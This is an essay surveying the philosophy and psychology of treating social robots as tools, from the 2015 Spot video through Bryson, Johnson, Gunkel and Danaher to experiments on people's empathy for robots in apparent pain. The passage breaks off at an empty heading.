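# Treating social robots as mere tools, and whether it corrodes empathy

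## Social robots, moral status and the conflict between knowing and feeling

Social robots are machines designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or other social cues. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about how people should treat them. Some hold that a social robot is an artefact like any other, that nobody owes it anything, and that people should treat it as a tool. Critics reply that people feel for these machines whether they want to or not, and that those who habitually override the feeling may grow callous towards other people. Several writers start from the same case, a 2015 YouTube video.

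On 9 February of that year Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company then owned by Google, released a video of a four-legged robot called Spot. The company issued no press release and gave no interviews. As Ackerman (2015) noted in *Spot Is Boston Dynamics' Nimble New Quadruped Robot*, it gave viewers a four-sentence description, including that Spot runs on electricity and hydraulics and weighs about 160 pounds (73 kg). In the video Spot climbs hills and stairs. It also walks down an office corridor, where a man kicks it in the side. Its legs scramble, but it regains its balance and walks on. The kick was an engineering demonstration of how hard Spot is to knock over. The video had close to a million views within a day, according to Live Science's *Meet Spot*.

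Many viewers disliked seeing Spot kicked. A writer at the online magazine Complex (2015) called the kick "so cruel" but conceded that Spot is not a real dog. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quoted a Reddit user who knew that the robot was "not sentient" but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. The animal-rights group PETA told CNNMoney that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. A reporter at The Independent thought the whirr of the motors sounded a little like whimpering. Boston Dynamics had apparently foreseen how the scene would look, since the video closes with a disclaimer that no robots were harmed in its making.

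Hardly any of these people were wrong about what Spot is. They knew that it felt nothing, and they winced.

Online comments come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thought. For *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) measured opinion more carefully. They showed each of 160 paid online volunteers one clip of either a robot vacuum cleaner or a Boston Dynamics robot, which a person hit or pushed in some clips. Those who saw the rough treatment rated it from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The average was 3.91 for Spot, just below the midpoint of 4, and 3.13 for the human-shaped Atlas. People who saw Spot mistreated considered it no more deserving of protection than did people who saw it open a door undisturbed. Only about 65 participants answered the question about right and wrong, so the averages are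 rough, but they suggest that the outrage of February 2015 was not typical. The questionnaire asked for opinions and did not record reactions, so it is unknown how many participants winced and then judged the treatment acceptable.

### What counts as a social robot

Researchers are reluctant to define "robot". When they do, according to *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023), they usually mean a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and motors or other actuators that let it respond in order to perform some task. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this definition. A social robot must also be designed to interact with people as another person would, or at least as a pet would.

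Paro, a well-known social robot, looks like a baby seal and responds to touch. Some people, including elderly people in care, find it soothing. Pepper has a stylised human form and has accompanied funerals, among other jobs. Sony's Aibo is a robot dog that wags its tail and, in later models, speaks. When Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting the older models, some owners took the news as a death sentence for a pet. People in Japan have held funeral ceremonies for Aibos.

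By this definition Spot is not a social robot. Boston Dynamics designed it for stairs and rough ground, and gave it a cluster of sensors where a dog would have a head. People who watched the video pitied it anyway, probably because of the way it moves. SiliconANGLE (2015) compared its stumble and recovery to those of a deer or a dog after a sudden kick. The makers of Paro and Aibo deliberately design for a response that Boston Dynamics got as a by-product, so people are likely to feel more for a machine that has eyes, a voice and a name.

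### Moral patients, and duties regarding things

Ethicists distinguish the moral agent, who acts, from the moral patient, who is acted on. A moral patient can be wronged, so others owe it duties. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while a stone is neither.

The usual test for whether something is a moral patient is sentience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) traces this test to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. The reasoning is that any being with a certain property has a certain moral status, this being has the property, and therefore it has the status. A robot that feels nothing lacks the property, so the argument does not give it that status.

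Nearly the whole debate over the tool view assumes that today's robots feel nothing. Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, confines his argument to "mindless humanoids", robots that behave as if they had beliefs and desires but have neither. Most authors share his doubt that current robots are sentient, though Nyholm et al. also report some who think engineers could one day build a conscious robot. Nobody can observe another being's inner life directly, but this applies equally to toasters and gives no particular reason to worry about Spot. If Spot could suffer, kicking it would be wrong for the same reason as kicking a dog, and we would not need a theory of how the kick affects the man to explain why.

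People can have duties concerning a robot even if they owe the robot nothing. If a care home resident is fond of her Paro and a visitor throws it across the room in front of her, he wrongs her by failing in a duty *regarding* the robot that he owed *to* her. Navon takes this distinction from the philosopher Anne Gerdes, who found it in Immanuel Kant's account of how people should treat animals. Duties regarding a robot may be owed to its owner, to bystanders or, on Kant's view, to oneself. The last kind is the one in dispute, because it would apply even when a person is alone with a robot he owns.

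The most common argument that people owe it to themselves not to kick their own property appeals to virtue and vice. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a virtue, such as kindness, is a settled disposition to feel, judge and act well in some area of life, and a vice, such as cruelty, is a settled disposition to do so badly. These dispositions form through repetition. In *Why Care About Robots?*, which opens with the Spot video, Coeckelbergh (2018) considers this probably the strongest ethical argument against mistreating robots, because repeated mistreatment shapes a person's character for the worse even though the robot suffers no wrong. The argument concerns what people do habitually and in what spirit, so a single kick proves little about someone's character, and an engineer who shoves a robot to test its balance need not be cruel.

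### Anthropomorphism and three kinds of empathy

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human mental states or traits to something that is not human. Even minimal cues can trigger it. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple moving geometric figures, and the viewers attributed motives and personalities to the figures. People often attribute animal rather than human traits to robots, as with Spot, and some authors call this zoomorphism.

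People can attribute feelings to a thing without believing that it has them. A child who says her teddy bear is sad doesn't expect anyone to call a doctor. Adults similarly say that the printer hates them. Most people's attitude to social robots is somewhere between full belief and a figure of speech. They talk to the robot, stroke it and take care not to drop it, but if asked, they would deny that it minds how it is treated.

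"Empathy" is a slipperier word, because people use it for three things that can occur separately:

- **Sharing a feeling.** Someone sees a car door close on a stranger's fingers and flinches. Psychologists call this affective empathy.
- **Reading a mental state.** Someone works out from a colleague's face that she is bored. This is cognitive empathy, and a good swindler has a great deal of it.
- **Caring about another's welfare.** Someone wants things to go well for another person and is prepared to help. A nurse can have this concern in abundance and remain quite calm.

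Each kind of empathy goes wrong differently when it is directed at a robot. A viewer who flinches when a robot is kicked shares a feeling that nobody is having. An owner's reading of her robot dog as lonely is mistaken if taken literally. Concern for a robot's welfare has no object, since nothing that happens to the robot is good or bad for it. The debate about robots therefore needs a loose sense of "empathy" that covers both feeling with another and being moved by its apparent feelings, whether or not it has any.

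The differences matter for the fear that treating robots as tools makes people callous. A surgeon learns not to flinch at an incision but still cares about her patients. Someone who learned to ignore a robot's cries might likewise stop flinching without losing concern for others. Critics of the tool view need to show that people also become less concerned, or at least behave worse, and evidence about flinching alone is not enough.

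### The gap between reason and experience

The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gave the standard description of the conflict in the Spot comments. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he observes that most people say no when asked whether robots in general have moral status. Yet people who live with a Paro or the toy dinosaur Pleo cuddle it, talk to it as they would to a baby and make sure it does not fall, though they usually know perfectly well that it is a machine. Their beliefs about the robot conflict with how they experience and treat it, which Navon and others call the gap problem.

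People felt guilty about robot dogs before Spot existed. In 2004 The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* described a woman in Massachusetts who felt guilty because her robot dog, Lila, was getting less playtime than the other two animals in the house. When a buyer came with $850, she felt guiltier still and decided not to sell. Her case is more telling than a comment under a video because she turned down money.

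Coeckelbergh rejects the view that such people are simply mistaken and should correct themselves. He argues that it doesn't explain how people act, and that it requires dismissing every response except the "correct" one as childish or ignorant. He proposes looking at how the robot appears to people when they interact with it, rather than asking which properties it has. "Mere machine" then becomes one of several ways of seeing the robot, and not automatically the best.

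He is right about ignorance. The Reddit user who felt a twinge of guilt already knew that the robot was a machine. But his second step does not follow from the first. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them, and seeing the difference doesn't make you childish or ignorant. A defender of the tool view can say the same about Spot: the wince is normal, it persists in people who know better, and it isn't evidence of what anyone owes the robot. But the comparison doesn't settle how to live with the wince, because ignoring an apparent cry of pain several times a day for years might harm a person in a way that ignoring how two lines look does not.

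### The dilemma

People who live with social robots therefore have to decide whether to act on what they know about the robot or on what they feel toward it, and Navon sees a danger in either choice.

People can follow their reason and treat the robot as a tool, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson urges. But then, the argument goes, they must keep overriding their sympathy, and the habit may harden them. Navon adds that the better robots get at imitating people, the more owning one and ordering it about will resemble keeping a slave. He fears that owners will come to treat other people more like objects, though he does not expect them to start enslaving people.

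Or they can follow their experience and treat the robot as a companion, but then the relationship may mislead them. Only the human feels anything in it, and people used to that may lose interest in relationships in which someone feels something back. They may start to avoid other people because they find them difficult. They may give a machine the money or care that a human being needed, and its designer can exploit their attachment. The relationship is more likely to distort what they value than what they believe, since none of this requires them to believe that the robot is conscious. The woman who kept Lila, for example, knew what Lila was.

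Navon proposes that owners treat the robot as a servant and behave courteously towards it, which tries to avoid both dangers. How much owners need this solution depends on how real the dangers are. Both are predictions about how habits affect people, and Navon argues for them mainly by drawing on other thinkers, among them Kant, the philosopher Martin Buber and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, without measurements of how robot owners later treat anyone. The danger in the tool view also threatens only people who feel something for the robot and suppress it. Someone who has never felt more for a Paro than for a cushion has no such feeling to suppress, so if the tool view harms him, it must do so in some other way.

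## The instrumental stance

How much sympathy a robot's owner would have to suppress depends on what the tool view asks of her. Someone who calls a social robot "just a tool" may be making any of four claims:

- the factual claim, that the robot is an artefact and experiences nothing;
- the status claim, that nobody owes the robot anything for its own sake;
- the attitude claim, that people should think of the robot as a tool;
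- the conduct claim, that people may treat the robot however they like.

The instrumental stance consists of the claims about fact, status and attitude. Someone can accept all three and still reject the conduct claim. For example, a hospital's defibrillator feels nothing, nobody owes it anything, and everyone who uses it thinks of it as a tool. A visitor who smashes it still does wrong, because patients need it and it belongs to the hospital.

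A machine that its owner abuses in private is a harder case. To conclude that the owner may do as he likes, we need the further premise that people do nothing wrong with their own property as long as they harm nobody else. Kant would reject this premise because he thought that people also have duties to themselves, and anyone who thinks cruelty is a vice even when it has no victim would reject it too. The premise may be true, but it is a general view about morality that no fact about robots supports.

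The claim that people should regard robots as tools doesn't follow from the facts about robots either. The audience at a puppet theatre know that the puppet is wood and that they owe it nothing, yet nobody thinks they should regard it as wood during the show. Anyone who makes the claim about robots has to show that regarding them as something else does harm.

### What it costs to treat a robot as a person

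In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argued that robots should be servants that people own, which is what she meant by "slaves". Critics have attacked both the word and the argument. She made four claims: having servants is good and useful, provided nobody is dehumanised; a robot can be a servant without being a person; it is right and natural for people to own robots; and it would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons. Her definition of a robot is broad enough to include a digital assistant that listens and talks.

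Bryson had seen how readily people make the mistake she warns against. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. As Bryson reads him, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating anything as an agent if attributing intentions to it best explains its behaviour, because trivialising a sentient being would be too serious a mistake. Bryson replies that mistaking an object for an agent also does harm.

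One of her concerns is the time and money a person puts into a robot. She would measure the harm by how much he spends, what he gives up to spend it, and whether he and the people he neglects end up better or worse off. She thinks people have a limited capacity for social relationships and increasingly use it up on radio, television and computer games, which feel sociable and carry less risk. A robot companion would be the next step. Its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory and switch it off when he wants to go to bed early.

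The worry is plausible, but Bryson has little evidence for it. She cites research on the decline of community life in the twentieth century and suggests that entertainment explains it, but she has no data on whether people with robots see less of their friends. She also concedes that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, so attachment to a robot could leave some owners better off. By her own test, we can't tell whether the woman who turned down $850 for her robot dog made a mistake unless we know what else she would have done with the money and the playtime.

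A second problem is that responsibility shifts from people to machines. Bryson gives the everyday example of an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport. Her more serious example is the battlefield robot that supposedly makes ethical decisions. If the public accepts that a robot can be to blame for a death, the commanders who sent it and the company that built it have an excuse. She holds that when a tool does damage, the fault lies with its operator or, if the tool was badly made, its manufacturer.

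She is right about blame, but her point supports only part of the stance. It gives a reason not to treat robots as moral agents, whereas the claim about status concerns moral patients, and she conflates the two in her 2010 chapter. People who owe their dog decent treatment are still answerable if it bites a child. People could likewise owe a robot something and still hold its maker responsible for what it does.

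The third harm Bryson describes, and the one she explains least, is that calling machines persons devalues people. The idea seems to be that if we call anything that senses, acts, remembers and speaks a person, the word no longer marks what matters about human beings. She does not show that thinking well of robots makes anyone think less of people.

Even if all three harms are real, they justify only a mild claim about people's attitudes toward robots. Bryson doesn't object to people naming their robots or petting them. She notes that some people talk to their plants, and that friends and relatives help them remember the plants don't understand. She wants most people to know that robots are machines, and to spend time and money on them roughly in proportion to their usefulness. An owner can meet both demands and still feel a pang when someone kicks the robot. The owner has to overrule that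 feeling only when acting on it would mean giving something up, as in Bryson's extreme case of a fire in which someone must choose between saving a robot and saving a person. Navon's dilemma depends on the assumption that anyone who treats a robot as a tool must habitually override their sympathy, but Bryson asks for much less.

She does not make the conduct claim either. She holds that owners have no ethical obligations to their robots beyond what society counts as "common sense and decency", which "would apply to any artifact". Someone can abuse a robot only in the way he can abuse a car, a piano or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. People disapprove of an owner who takes a sledgehammer to a rare car, though no law forbids it, and if a robot were a unique work of art, they would owe it what they owe other works of art. In her summary, people have obligations *regarding* robots but not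 really *to* them, the same distinction Navon takes from Gerdes.

Bryson probably meant this as a small concession, but it could be a large one. Whether people see the treatment of an artefact as decent depends on what the artefact is like and who is watching. Few people would mind a man kicking his own couch, but many may find it indecent if he kicks a machine that screams and begs him to stop. Bryson's chapter contains no argument that they are wrong.

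### Moral status as a choice

Most defenders of the status claim infer it from the factual claim, arguing that only beings that can feel are moral patients and that robots can't feel. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, defends it differently. She thinks a robot could be a moral patient, because societies decide who or what has that status, and some already give it to particular books and flags. People therefore can't settle what they owe a robot by examining it, and have to ask whether they should give it the status and who would benefit if they did.

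Unlike with animals, people decide both what moral status to give a robot and what kind of robot to build. Bryson assumes that a moral system should be coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible, then asks who would gain from making robots moral patients. For people, the gain would mostly be to their vanity, though she allows that giving machines moral status might in the long run be a simpler way to control very complex ones. People would lose when customers waste on a robot what their children or parents need, or when citizens blame a robot instead of a politician for unnecessary deaths in war. Robots would lose nothing by going without the status, provided that their builders never gave them a fear of injury or a longing for higher rank, and leaving a machine unbuilt does not wrong it. She concludes that people are obliged not to build machines to which they would be obliged,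 though she admits that this part of the argument is still open to debate.

In the later journal version, Bryson (2018) states her underlying assumption that ethics is the set of behaviour that maintains a society. If she is right, it makes sense to ask whether a society would do well to count robots as moral patients. But many people would say that torturing a dog was wrong before any society forbade it, because of what it does to the dog. On their view, societies discover who the moral patients are and can get the answer wrong, as slave-owning societies did. Bryson prefers to say that morality changes along with society.

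The disagreement matters in practice only if a robot might feel, because both sides conclude that nobody owes anything to a robot that feels nothing. Bryson says we can stay agnostic about whether machines have experiences, since we can leave suffering out when we design their motivations. She adds that many existing systems act on their own initiative without suffering. But someone who didn't know whether machines have experiences could not be sure they had left suffering out.

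Bryson says the best argument she knows against her position is that people who mistreat something resembling a human may come to treat humans or animals worse. Most of her critics rely on this argument. She answers that robots should not deceive people about what they are.

### The people behind the machine

Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) supports the factual claim with a different argument. Johnson, a philosopher of technology, asks whether computer systems can be moral agents. She argues that they will remain products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently and interactively they behave in future. On the standard account she uses, an action has to meet five conditions: the agent has an internal mental state that includes an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the internal state causes the outward behaviour; the behaviour has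 an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers can plausibly meet every condition except the first. In her view they have no intention to act, because such an intention comes from freedom, and she thinks we cannot know whether an unpredictable machine is free in the way people are.

Johnson illustrates the point with a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody else is near it, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine is there and why it explodes as it does. She says the same of a program that learns to break into computers by methods its designer can't predict. If the designer and the user don't know what the program will do, they have taken a risk and are still responsible for it.

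Critics of the tool view often cite Johnson as a spokeswoman for it, but she rejects the idea that machines are morally neutral. She says a landmine is far from neutral, and she calls computer systems "moral entities" because people build purposes into them. Her paper leaves open what, if anything, people owe a robot. She took up that question later with Mario Verdicchio in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018). They argue that comparisons with animals mislead us about the moral status of humanoid robots and about how treating robots badly affects the way people treat each other. The main difference, according to a University of Bergen summary of the paper, is that animals suffer and robots do not.

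Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher, think that even Bryson concedes too much. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), they argue that a robot is not the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights to, so nobody can enslave it either. They argue from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from lived experience. In their view, being human means living in a body and among other people, and artefacts are part of how humans do this. They see a robot as more like a blind person's cane, which extends her reach, than like the person holding it.

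They are also the clearest example of people who accept that robots have no rights and still reject the conduct claim. They think we should take care of artefacts, because an artefact may be the product of hard work, an expression of someone's creativity or a present from a friend. Looking after such a thing shows respect for the person who made or gave it.

*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), which Birhane and van Dijk wrote with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, adds an ethical argument and a legal one. The ethical argument is that machines already harm the people with the least power, so the urgent task is to limit machines, and talk of robot rights distracts from it. In an example from Birhane and van Dijk's 2020 paper, a Starship Technologies delivery robot blocked a kerb ramp in October 2019 and left a wheelchair user stuck in the road. They say that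 asking whether the robot has a right to use the pavement in such a case is like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

The legal argument is that robot rights would in practice resemble corporate rights. Companies have used those rights to weaken protections for workers, consumers and voters. Birhane and colleagues expect robot makers to do the same by programming machines to claim a right to be left alone, which would let the makers escape regulation. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) repeats the comparison in arguing against technology investors who want the law to count robots as persons.

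The legal argument is strong against court-enforced rights, because a company would own the robot and could pay for the lawyers. It has no bearing on whether an owner does wrong when he torments his robot at home. The argument about distraction is weaker, because Birhane and colleagues do not show that people who worry about robots would otherwise have worried about wheelchair users, and someone can worry about both.

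None of these defenders of the status claim goes on to say that people may do as they like:

| | Does the robot experience anything? | Does anyone owe it anything for its own sake? | How should people think of it? | May they treat it as they like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson | No | No, and societies should keep it so | As a servant they own, or an extension of themselves | No: common sense and decency apply |
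| Johnson | It has no mental states | Not discussed in 2006 | As part of what its makers and users do | Not discussed |
| Birhane and van Dijk | No | No: the question makes no sense | As part of human life, never as a slave | No: people should take care of artefacts |

The step from calling robots tools to concluding that any treatment of them is acceptable is easier to find in the work of critics of the instrumental stance. David Gunkel's *The Rights of Machines* describes the ordinary view of technology as one on which care robots are mere tools "and therefore something we do not really need to care about". The "therefore" is Gunkel's, though he may well be right that ordinary people reason this way. A critic who worries about the effects of the word "tool" has to ask what owners will take it to mean, whatever philosophers meant by it, and a closer reading of Bryson won't answer that.

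### Relational and behaviourist rivals

Gunkel, who teaches communication at Northern Illinois University, objects to deciding moral status by looking for a property such as sentience. He argues that philosophers have never agreed on whether the property should be reason, speech, consciousness, the capacity to suffer or something else, and that powerful people have used such tests to exclude women, slaves and foreigners. Even if everyone agreed on suffering, nobody could observe it directly in another being. Simroid, a robot on which dental students practice, cries out when a student does something that would hurt a patient, but the cry doesn't show that the robot feels pain. Engineers could try to build a robot that did feel pain, but they would have to hurt it to show that they had succeeded.

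He and Coeckelbergh therefore propose to start from relationships. On this view, what people owe a thing develops as they live with it and talk about it, without their first having to settle whether it has an inner life. The MIT Press Reader's *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* adds that both camps assume everything is either a person or property, a division it calls arguably arbitrary.

The complaint about persons and property is fair. In many countries a dog is its owner's property, yet the owner may not torture it, so the law already allows for things in between. The relational view also describes well how a Paro becomes important to somebody, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. A nurse may see the care home's Paro as equipment while a resident sees it as a companion, and the relational view gives no way to decide which of them is right. On this view, a company could also raise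 its product's moral standing by giving it bigger eyes. And a person to whom nobody relates, such as a hermit, surely doesn't matter less because of that. Birhane and van Dijk answer the argument from the history of exclusion by saying that putting women and slaves on the same list as robots demeans the women and the slaves. People wronged them by using them as instruments, and a robot is an instrument.

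Coeckelbergh has also defended a more modest position, which gives robots only "indirect" standing. On this view, another person's attachment to a robot is reason enough not to hit it, as with the care home resident and her Paro. It is also enough that hitting the robot would show bad character, that it would spoil a project on which the person and the robot work together, or that someone is seriously unsure whether the robot has moral standing of its own. Bryson could accept the reason about attachment without changing her position, since it creates only a duty regarding the robot.

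The philosopher John Danaher disagrees with her more directly. His view, known as ethical behaviourism, is that behaviour alone can be enough for moral status. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being we already accept as a moral patient, then we should accept the robot as one too, whatever goes on inside it. The view is attractive because it applies the same standard to robots and people. I have never observed my neighbour's pain either, so I rely on what he says and does.

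But I have more to go on than another person's behaviour. I also know that he has a body like mine and that nobody designed him to convince me. Simroid cries out because engineers wanted dental students to be careful. They would have given it the cry whether or not it felt anything, so the cry is poor evidence that it does. Danaher's view may also set the threshold low enough for fairly simple machines to pass. Bryson's worry would then become pressing, because people would owe time and money, and perhaps even have to risk their own safety, for things that gain nothing from it. Danaher's rule is better suited to a machine whose behaviour nobody had scripted. In that case, a defender of the tool view would need other evidence about what the machine feels.

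### If a robot could feel

So far the stance has rested on the assumption that robots have no experiences, but some researchers no longer take this for granted about machines in general. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Butlin, Harding and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have "robust agency", roughly the ability to pursue goals of their own, and that either might make them moral patients. They don't claim that any system is conscious now. They mainly discuss language models, the programs behind chatbots, but the same question would arise for a social robot controlled by one. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. They warn that people could do grave harm by neglecting machines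 that matter morally or, as Bryson also worries, by caring for machines that don't.

If a robot did turn out to suffer, the status claim would fail, at least for anyone who thinks that suffering makes a being a moral patient. Birhane and van Dijk could no longer say that the question of rights makes no sense, unless they could show why a suffering machine still differs from a suffering animal. Bryson could still conclude that the builder was wrong to make such a machine, but its owner would have to decide how to treat it. Bryson did consider that useful intelligence might require pain, and said that people should then stop, deliberate, and settle by law and custom how much moral status to permit.

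A good deal of the stance would remain. The robot would still be an artefact, and Johnson's argument that its makers and users are responsible for what it does would hold, much as it does for people who breed and train dogs. People could keep using the robot, just as they use guide dogs while owing them food, rest and kindness. Bryson's costs would still be real, but an owner would have to weigh them against the robot's interests and could no longer decide how much to spend on it based only on its usefulness.

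Bryson also wants the public to be told that robots do not suffer. In 2010 she wrote that owners should know this, and she thought it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer even by trying. By 2025 opinion researchers had taken up the question, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers what AI researchers and the public believe about it, though their beliefs can't settle whether a machine feels anything. It still seems safe to say that a Paro or an Aibo does not suffer, but a company that says the same of a more capable robot should be able to explain how it knows.

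## Natural empathy for robots

Critics' argument against treating social robots as mere tools depends on people feeling something for robots, whether or not the robots feel anything. It also depends on that feeling being involuntary, since people wouldn't have to override a feeling they could choose not to have. Psychologists have repeatedly tested whether people respond to a robot's apparent pain, but it is harder to test whether they can choose not to.

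### Watching a robot in apparent pain

The best-known experiment used Pleo, a toy dinosaur. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) showed volunteers one video of someone treating a Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, forty people watched the videos, and the Pleo purred and babbled in the kind one and made crying and choking noises in the other. Some had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, while the rest had never seen one.

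The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal. Afterwards they reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for the robot. Having played with a Pleo made no difference. Other researchers later repeated the comparison with 62 people and coded their facial movements. Movements that psychologists associate with unpleasantness were more common among those who watched the torture.

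Arousal is useful evidence because people can't easily fake it to please an experimenter, but it doesn't show which feeling they have. In IEEE Spectrum's *Brain scans show humans feel for robots*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten said the idea of the video amused her even as she felt bad for the dinosaur, and amusement is arousing too. The sound of choking may also be unpleasant no matter what makes it. The case that the viewers felt for the Pleo therefore depends on both the arousal and the questionnaires.

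In her group's next experiment, fourteen people lay in a brain scanner and watched someone treat a human, a small green robot or a green box either affectionately or violently. When the treatment was affectionate, the scans showed no difference between responses to the human and the robot in the limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. When it was violent, the responses were similar but differed enough to suggest more distress and concern for the human, which the viewers also reported. Fourteen people is a very small sample, though, so failing to find a difference between human and robot is weak evidence that there isn't one.

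To time the response, researchers in Japan placed electrodes on the scalps of 15 students and showed them photographs of a human or a robot hand. Some showed an everyday accident, such as a knife cutting a finger, and others showed the same scene with the knife safely to one side. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the students' brain activity differed clearly between the painful and the harmless scenes only for human hands. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, it differed for both kinds of hand. The researchers suggested that empathy for a robot is weaker at first because it is harder to take a robot's perspective. They were right to add a caution, because a direct test of whether the two kinds of hand differed in the earlier period narrowly missed statistical significance.

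Even a response at half a second can depend on attention. Earlier work with pictures of people in pain had found that this late activity shrinks when viewers pay attention to something else, and the researchers in Japan kept their students' attention on the pain by regularly asking whether a picture was painful. Activity that appears sooner and doesn't depend on attention would be better evidence that the response is involuntary. The students did show some early activity, at about 200 milliseconds, for both kinds of hand, but it ran in the opposite direction from earlier findings, so it is hard to interpret. People who look at a robot's injury probably can't help reacting to it, but they may still be able to attend to something else, as a nurse does when she watches the resident and hardly notices the Paro.

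It is also unclear which kind of empathy these experiments measured. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, argues that robot researchers often treat empathy and sympathy as the same thing and have largely overlooked a more basic form of empathy. When we see a man crying, we usually just see that he is sad, without imagining ourselves in his place or working anything out. A questionnaire about how sorry people felt does not measure this basic empathy, which is probably closest to what critics of the tool view mean when they say that feeling for robots is natural.

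### Hitting a robot and switching it off

People may feel sorry for a robot in a video and still treat the robot in front of them as a toy. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) tested this in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They asked 101 volunteers to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then told them without warning to hit it with a mallet. The toy moved around for some volunteers and stayed still for others.

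Some volunteers also read a few lines about the toy before they had to strike it. In one version, the toy was called Frank, liked to play, and had red as a favourite colour. In another, it was an unnamed object that had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly since. The researchers timed how long each person waited before striking, including any time spent asking questions such as "Will it hurt him?", and recorded a refusal as one second more than the longest delay.

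People who had read nothing waited 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who had read about Frank and 6.1 for those who had read about the escape. Both increases only just reached statistical significance. Movement made no overall difference, although the researchers had expected people to hesitate more over a moving toy. A story had its clearest effect when the toy was still, with an average delay of 6.5 seconds, against 2.6 without one.

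People can hesitate for reasons other than sympathy, such as thinking the toy is expensive or wondering whether they heard the instruction correctly. Darling and colleagues therefore gave the volunteers a questionnaire about how readily they feel compassion for others. The half who scored as more compassionate waited 6.4 seconds and the rest 3.6. Worry about breaking something valuable would not explain that gap. Many volunteers also gave sympathy as their reason for hesitating. The volunteers filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, so those who had just balked at hitting Frank may have rated themselves as kinder than they otherwise would have. Even so, these results are better evidence of sympathy than a delay alone.

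The effect of the stories complicates the claim that empathy for robots is natural. People were more reluctant to hit a motionless plastic robot after reading a few sentences about it, so their reluctance depended partly on what they had been told. People may not choose to feel for a robot, but whoever introduces it can partly control how much they feel.

Every owner switches her robot off, though few will ever take a mallet to one. Bryson counted the off switch among a robot companion's attractions. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, studied switching off with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, drawing up a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game. The robot talked sociably with some participants and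 kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the interaction.

Afterwards, a voice over a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then begged "Please do not switch me off!" and claimed to be scared that it would not get light again. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that people who heard this took about three times as long to decide, and that 13 of them left the robot on. Most participants switched it off.

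People hesitated longest to switch off the robot when the plea came from one that had only talked about the task, although the researchers had predicted the most reluctance with the sociable robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression these people had formed, in which case some of the delay was surprise. Participants also liked the task-focused robot less, and those who liked it less found the episode less stressful. This link between stress and liking is what we would expect from sympathy, but hesitation didn't follow the same pattern.

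Leaving the robot on was also an easy choice. People heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off, but not that they had to, so anyone who complied with the robot's request lost nothing. A more revealing test would measure how many people leave a pleading robot on when it keeps them awake. The experiment does show that ordinary use, without any cruelty, can set off the conflict between knowing and feeling. But the conflict arose because the experimenters had scripted a plea, and most people who switch off a robot hear no objection.

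People's unease about hurting a robot seems to restrain them very little when someone in charge tells them to continue. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and others used a robot as the victim. Milgram told volunteers to give a person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers didn't know were fake. In the version that Bartneck's group copied, 40 per cent went up to the maximum of 450 volts. With a robot, everyone did, although they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for it. In another experiment, everyone obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while doing it. The laughter may have released tension, as it seems to have done for some of Milgram's volunteers, or the participants may have been enjoying themselves.

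People evidently override their sympathy for a robot without much trouble. Defenders of the tool view can find this somewhat reassuring, while critics can reply that the ease worries them. These experiments can't settle the matter because they did not measure how the volunteers later treated people.

### Humanlike appearance

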